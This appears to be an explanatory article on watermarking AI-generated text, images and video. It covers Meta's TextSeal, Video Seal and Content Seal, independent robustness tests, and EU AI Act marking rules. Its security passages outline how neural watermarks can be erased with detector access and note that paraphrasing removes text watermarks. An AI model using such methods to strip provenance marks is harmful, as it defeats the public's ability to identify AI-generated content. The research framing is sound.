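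In a watermarked version of one passage from *A Christmas Carol*, about 200 tokens were enough to detect the watermark with a p-value of 1.7 in 100,000. The new version scored 0.90 out of 1 on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. But Scrooge's joke to the ghost, "There's more of gravy than of grave about you", became "more of gristle than of flesh", which keeps some of the sense and loses the pun. The study relied on automatic measures, which do not detect this kind of loss.

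Code was much harder to watermark, because a rewritten program still has to work. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at a high temperature, 71% of the rewritten programs passed their tests, and the detector caught 29% of those at a false positive rate of one in 1,000. With a 70-billion-parameter model, 90% passed, but the detector caught practically none of them, because the model's top choice for each token was usually too probable for the watermark to change.

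WaterMax also did badly in this study, which seems to conflict with Inria's results. The context width may partly explain the difference. Fernandez and colleagues derived each key from two preceding tokens, and Giboulot and Furon had already found that WaterMax needs a wider window.

The study also qualifies the first brick. Scoring each sequence once does not fully guarantee valid p-values, since some sequences are common in all human writing, and a given key may happen to give them high scores. The 2023 check pooled ten keys, which could hide a bad one. This time the researchers tried 50 keys for each configuration, kept the one whose p-values on unmarked text were closest to uniform, and checked it on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents. Anyone who deploys a text watermark should probably do the same, as it takes little work and has to be done only once per key.

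### TextSeal

Meta's current text watermark builds on the Aaronson-Kirchner scheme, which always gives the same answer to the same prompt when the key is fixed. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) restored some variety by switching at random between two keys. Its detector uses a small auxiliary model to estimate where the language model had several plausible options, and gives more weight to those tokens. This resembles the model-access test in Three Bricks, but the weights do not depend on the key, so the p-values stay reliable.

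The detector can also search a document for watermarked passages. It found 400 watermarked tokens in a document of 12,000 tokens, whereas a test on the whole text stopped working when the document reached about 4,000. The detector performed poorly when the researchers split the same 400 tokens into five scattered pieces.

On a million Wikipedia passages, the false positive rate never exceeded the stated rate. Watermarking hardly changed average scores on 12 benchmarks, although scores on the two programming benchmarks fell by about 2 points, which the researchers attribute mainly to small omissions such as a missing import line. Human judges rated 79% of 6,000 comparisons as ties, and preferred the watermarked answer 643 times and the unwatermarked one 620 times. Detection was weaker on short answers. In a test across five languages, with answers averaging 150 tokens, the detector caught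 63.3% of watermarked answers at a false positive rate of one in 1,000.

In October, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) found in *TextSeal2* that switching between keys had wasted part of the signal. The detector has no record of which key produced a token, so it averages the scores from both, and one of them is pure noise. TextSeal2 merges the two keys into one and varies its answers by mixing in fresh random numbers. For equally varied answers of 100 tokens, at a false positive rate of one in 1,000, its detection rate was 8 to 22 percentage points higher than TextSeal's, depending on the language model.

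The gain was also large with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up generation in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one accepts or replaces them. In this setting, TextSeal2 detected 89% of 200-token answers, compared with 71% for TextSeal. TextSeal2's detector still scores each sequence only once, a rule for which Sander and colleagues cite Three Bricks. Paraphrasing by another language model still removes almost every watermark of this kind, including TextSeal2's.

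## Are these watermarks used to trace AI output, and what stands in the way?

Meta started using watermarks in its products while Fernandez was a doctoral student. According to Fernandez's CV, he developed them for Imagine, an image generator with 100,000 daily users, and for the speech and audio systems Seamless and Audiobox. His later work was used in Movie Gen, Meta's video generator, and in Facebook videos and the Instagram feed, where automated copy detection saves $1.4 million a year. The CV does not list the method used in each product, so it is not evidence that Meta deployed Stable Signature.

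### What Meta has deployed and released

The video watermark is post-hoc, meaning that a filter in the video-processing software adds it to finished footage. In an engineering article, Meta (2025) described using it to detect AI-generated videos, establish who posted a video first, and identify the camera or software used to make it. The first version increased the data needed for a video of the same quality by about 20%, but engineers reduced this increase by choosing more carefully which frames to mark. They also had to rely on human inspection, because people could see flaws in videos that scored well on automatic quality measures. Watermarking papers often use these measures as evidence that a mark is invisible.

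Meta has released much of its research as free software under the name Meta Seal. The collection's website offers tools for images, video, audio and text under the MIT licence, including post-hoc programs, Stable Signature and DistSeal. Meta released Video Seal, its open video watermark, in December 2024. In an interview quoted in The Express Tribune's *Meta unveils tool to watermark AI-generated videos* (2024), Fernandez said it was meant to detect AI-generated videos and protect originality.

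Pixel Seal, which followed a year later for both images and video, builds on HiDDeN's design. The embedder works on a copy of the image shrunk to 256 by 256 pixels. The software then enlarges the pattern to fit the original and weakens it where people would notice it. During training, a third network tries to tell marked images from unmarked ones, which pushes the embedder to hide its pattern better. In his 2026 talk, Fernandez showed an example with 256 bits at a PSNR of about 48 dB. Stable Signature hides 48 bits at 30 dB, which means its mean squared difference from the unmarked image is about 60 times as large.

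Muse Image, the image generator that Meta released in July 2026, uses a watermark called Content Seal. In *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), Meta promised that the mark stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted", and previewed a public tool that checks for it. The tool reports only whether an image carries the mark, not which user made it. According to Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video*, this version of the technology is proprietary, unlike the tools in Meta Seal. Meta did not explain in the announcement whether it adds the mark during or after generation.

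Reuters tested the tool that month on 40 images from Muse Image. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 55% of them after Reuters cropped them to about a third to a half of their original size, GDN Online reported. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping can destroy the signal. With so few images, the true miss rate could plausibly be between 40% and 70%, but even 40% is hard to reconcile with what Meta had promised about cropping.

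In 2023, Stable Signature's detector still caught 84% of images after they were cropped to a tenth of the picture. That test and the Reuters test used different generators and possibly very different thresholds, and a strict threshold can miss an image whose mark is still partly readable. The Reuters result still weakens the argument that ordinary editing is no longer a serious problem.

### Why companies mark images after generation

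In the 2026 talk, Fernandez said that companies almost always use post-hoc watermarks, except for text. He explained why with the example of Tree-Ring, which places a pattern in the generator's starting noise. To find the pattern, the detector has to run the generation process backwards, step by step, which takes about 10 seconds per image. A platform that checked a billion images a day would need about 116,000 processors running continuously. Offering the detector to outsiders would also be very costly.

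Tree-Ring also ties detection to a particular generator. When the company replaces the generator, images from the old one stay in circulation, so the platform has to check every image against both generators, which doubles the computation.

Some of the obstacles are organisational. A company needs to be free to change its generator, and a watermark that requires fine-tuning adds a step to every release. Fernandez also noted that the people who build generators do not like others to change the sampling. Meta has to develop a post-hoc watermark anyway, because it sells camera glasses and a photograph has no generator to modify.

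Fernandez suggested training several embedders to work with a single extractor. A small embedder could run on a camera, and a larger one could mark generated images. Ideally, the company could also improve an embedder later without replacing the extractor.

Several of these objections do not apply to Stable Signature. Its extractor needs only one pass over an image, and a developer can fine-tune each new generator's decoder to match the same extractor, so new generators need not slow detection. But every release still needs this fine-tuning, and the method cannot mark photographs. The approach is therefore useful mainly for published models, and DistSeal is now the more robust option for those.

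### How much does security matter?

Fernandez acknowledged that post-hoc watermarks are easier to remove deliberately than those added during generation. Researchers disagree about how much effort to spend on this problem.

In their 2024 position paper, Fernandez and colleagues argued that two other questions deserved priority: how people should use and trust a detector's results, and how different companies' systems can work together. They wanted both regulatory and technical answers, which they found scarce in public debate. There is a reasonable case for these priorities, since a watermark that an expert can remove still marks the output of everyone who doesn't try to remove it.

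Gesny and Giboulot (2026), two Inria researchers, put more weight on security. Their paper, *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, compares Video Seal and Adobe's neural watermark TrustMark with a method that Furon and Patrick Bas published in 2008.

Broken-Arrows, the older method, uses no neural network. It converts an image into wavelet coefficients, numbers that describe its coarse and fine detail, and a secret key determines how to reduce these to a vector $r$ of 128 numbers. The key also defines 50 secret directions in the same 128-dimensional space. To mark an image, the software changes it so that its vector points more closely along the nearest of these directions. The detector then measures the angle $\theta$ between $r$ and the secret direction $k$, a vector of length one:

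$$\cos\theta = \frac{|r^T k|}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

If the vectors of unmarked images are equally likely to point in any direction, the chance that one of them lies within an angle $\theta$ of the line through $k$ is

$$P = 1 - I_{\cos^2\theta}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{M-1}{2}\right),$$

where $M$ is the number of dimensions and $I$ is the regularised incomplete beta function. In a space with 128 dimensions, nearly all random directions are close to a right angle from $k$. The detector can therefore accept a wide range of angles. With 50 secret directions, it can accept anything up to about 62 degrees and still have a false positive rate (FPR) of at most one in a million.

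Gesny and Giboulot applied the same test to the neural watermarks by treating the extractor's raw outputs as the vector and the signature as the secret direction. They whitened the outputs, as in Stable Signature, then marked 200 photographs with each method at a PSNR of 42 dB and set the false positive rate at one in a million.

The three methods differed little under ordinary processing. Only JPEG compression at quality 5, an extremely low setting, had any effect, and only TrustMark failed to withstand it. Video Seal was the most robust overall, only slightly ahead of Broken-Arrows.

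The differences were much larger for deliberate removal. With full knowledge of the detector, Gesny and Giboulot could erase the neural watermarks at a PSNR of around 60 dB, with changes far too small to see. Erasing Broken-Arrows from every image took larger changes, at a PSNR of about 40 dB, even though its key had been disclosed. When they had only the detector's yes-or-no answers, the gap between Broken-Arrows and the neural watermarks was still nearly 15 dB. Without any access to the detector, Broken-Arrows was the most secure of the three as long as the PSNR stayed at 35 dB or higher, but Video Seal did better when they allowed more damage to the image.

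Gesny and Giboulot attribute the weakness partly to blind spots in neural networks, where a tiny change to an image can alter the result, and partly to modern detectors' lack of a secret key. A company using Broken-Arrows could publish everything except the key, but a neural watermark's detector, such as Stable Signature's extractor, has to stay secret.

Gesny and Giboulot left out cropping and rotation, which modern methods usually handle, and tested only whether a mark was present, although Video Seal is designed to carry long messages. Their comparison therefore doesn't show that Meta should go back to a method from 2008. Furon, who co-designed Broken-Arrows, is also one of Gesny's doctoral advisers. Still, the gap is large, and the lack of a key is a weakness even if a watermark survives editing well. Meta's researchers don't deny the problem, and Meta Seal includes a tool for testing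 whether people can forge a watermark.

### What a detector can tell the public

Meta says in the FAQ quoted by Engadget that a negative result from the Content Seal tool means the image is unlikely to come from the Meta AI app or meta.ai. That claim is too strong for cropped images. Suppose people check 100 cropped images, 50 of them from Muse Image. At the miss rate Reuters found, about 28 of those 50 would test negative, along with the 50 other images. More than a third of the negative results would be wrong.

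A negative result is even weaker evidence that a human made the picture. When Engadget's reporter uploaded images from Meta's own older models, the tool did not recognise them.

Anyone can download the extractor for Meta's Video Seal, including people who want to attack the watermark. Meta offers Content Seal's detector only through a website, and Engadget's reporter reached a daily limit after checking a handful of images. The limit is inconvenient for journalists, but it also makes the detector harder to probe, whether or not Meta intended that.

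If a detector that only the company can inspect wrongly flagged a genuine photograph, the photographer would have no independent way to contest the result. In his 2026 talk, Fernandez left open how best to protect a detector that people query online and whether a secure open-source extractor is possible.

Companies' detectors also do not generally recognise each other's watermarks. In July 2026, Content Seal was incompatible with C2PA metadata and with SynthID, Google's watermark. SynthID is becoming more widely used. The European Broadcasting Union reports that OpenAI now embeds it in material from its tools, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency* (Massin, 2026) also names Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao and NVIDIA as partners. A fact-checker with a picture of unknown origin still has to try Meta's tool separately. Companies could share their detectors, but each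 extra copy of a neural detector increases the risk of a leak.

Even a readable watermark is of little use if platforms do not act on it. A March 2026 study by the online publication Indicator, summarised by the news standards body IPTC (2026), found that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube correctly labelled all the images and videos from OpenAI's models in its test, but it also found significant gaps on many platforms. Earlier in 2026, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, told the company it was concerned about inconsistent watermarking of content from Meta's own AI tools.

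### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable format so that software can detect it as AI-generated or manipulated. The European Commission says the rule covers images, audio, video and text. The marking must be as effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as is technically feasible, given the cost and the state of the art.

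The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave providers four more months, until 2 December 2026, for systems already on the market. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

Organisations that use AI systems have a separate duty to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

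A voluntary code of practice sets out how to meet these obligations. According to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June 2026, six independent experts led the drafting and more than 187 participants contributed. Fernandez, a Meta researcher, was a technical adviser on the code, so he had some influence on guidance that his employer would later follow.

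The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has not identified any single marking technique that meets the Act's standards, so providers need several layers, such as metadata and a watermark. Under the code, AI companies must also avoid deliberately removing metadata marks from material that people put into their systems, as far as technically feasible. IPTC (2026) adds that the companies' terms of use must prohibit users from intentionally removing metadata from AI-generated content.

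About 190 organisations had signed the code by the end of July 2026. The European Commission (2026) lists Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic among the signatories of the section on marking. These companies can use the code to demonstrate compliance, while companies that have not signed must convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. The advantage is more practical than legal, because Regulation 2026/1744 describes such codes as having limited legal effect and granting no presumption of conformity.

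In *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, Reinisch (2026), Meta's head of public policy for Europe, warned that a growing number of labels could overwhelm people and make regulation more complex. Reinisch also promised to help keep the approach interoperable. It is unclear whether a watermark that only Meta's own tool can read would satisfy the Act on interoperability.

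The legal difference between a model and a system matters a great deal for open models. An image generator's weights are a model, and an app that lets people use them is a system. The European Commission states that the marking obligation applies only to providers of systems. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the Commission's final guidelines keep open-source systems subject to Article 50 but distinguish them from open-source components, which include models. The guidelines apply only once the Commission has formally adopted them in all the official languages, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026).

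A lab that publishes only a model's weights therefore probably has no marking duty, but a company that builds an app on them does. The lab can still help by building a watermark into the weights, as Stable Signature and DistSeal do, so the app's images are marked from the start. Model providers can choose to sign the code for this purpose. Responsibility is less clear when someone downloads an unmarked model and generates images at home, because there may be no company providing a system.
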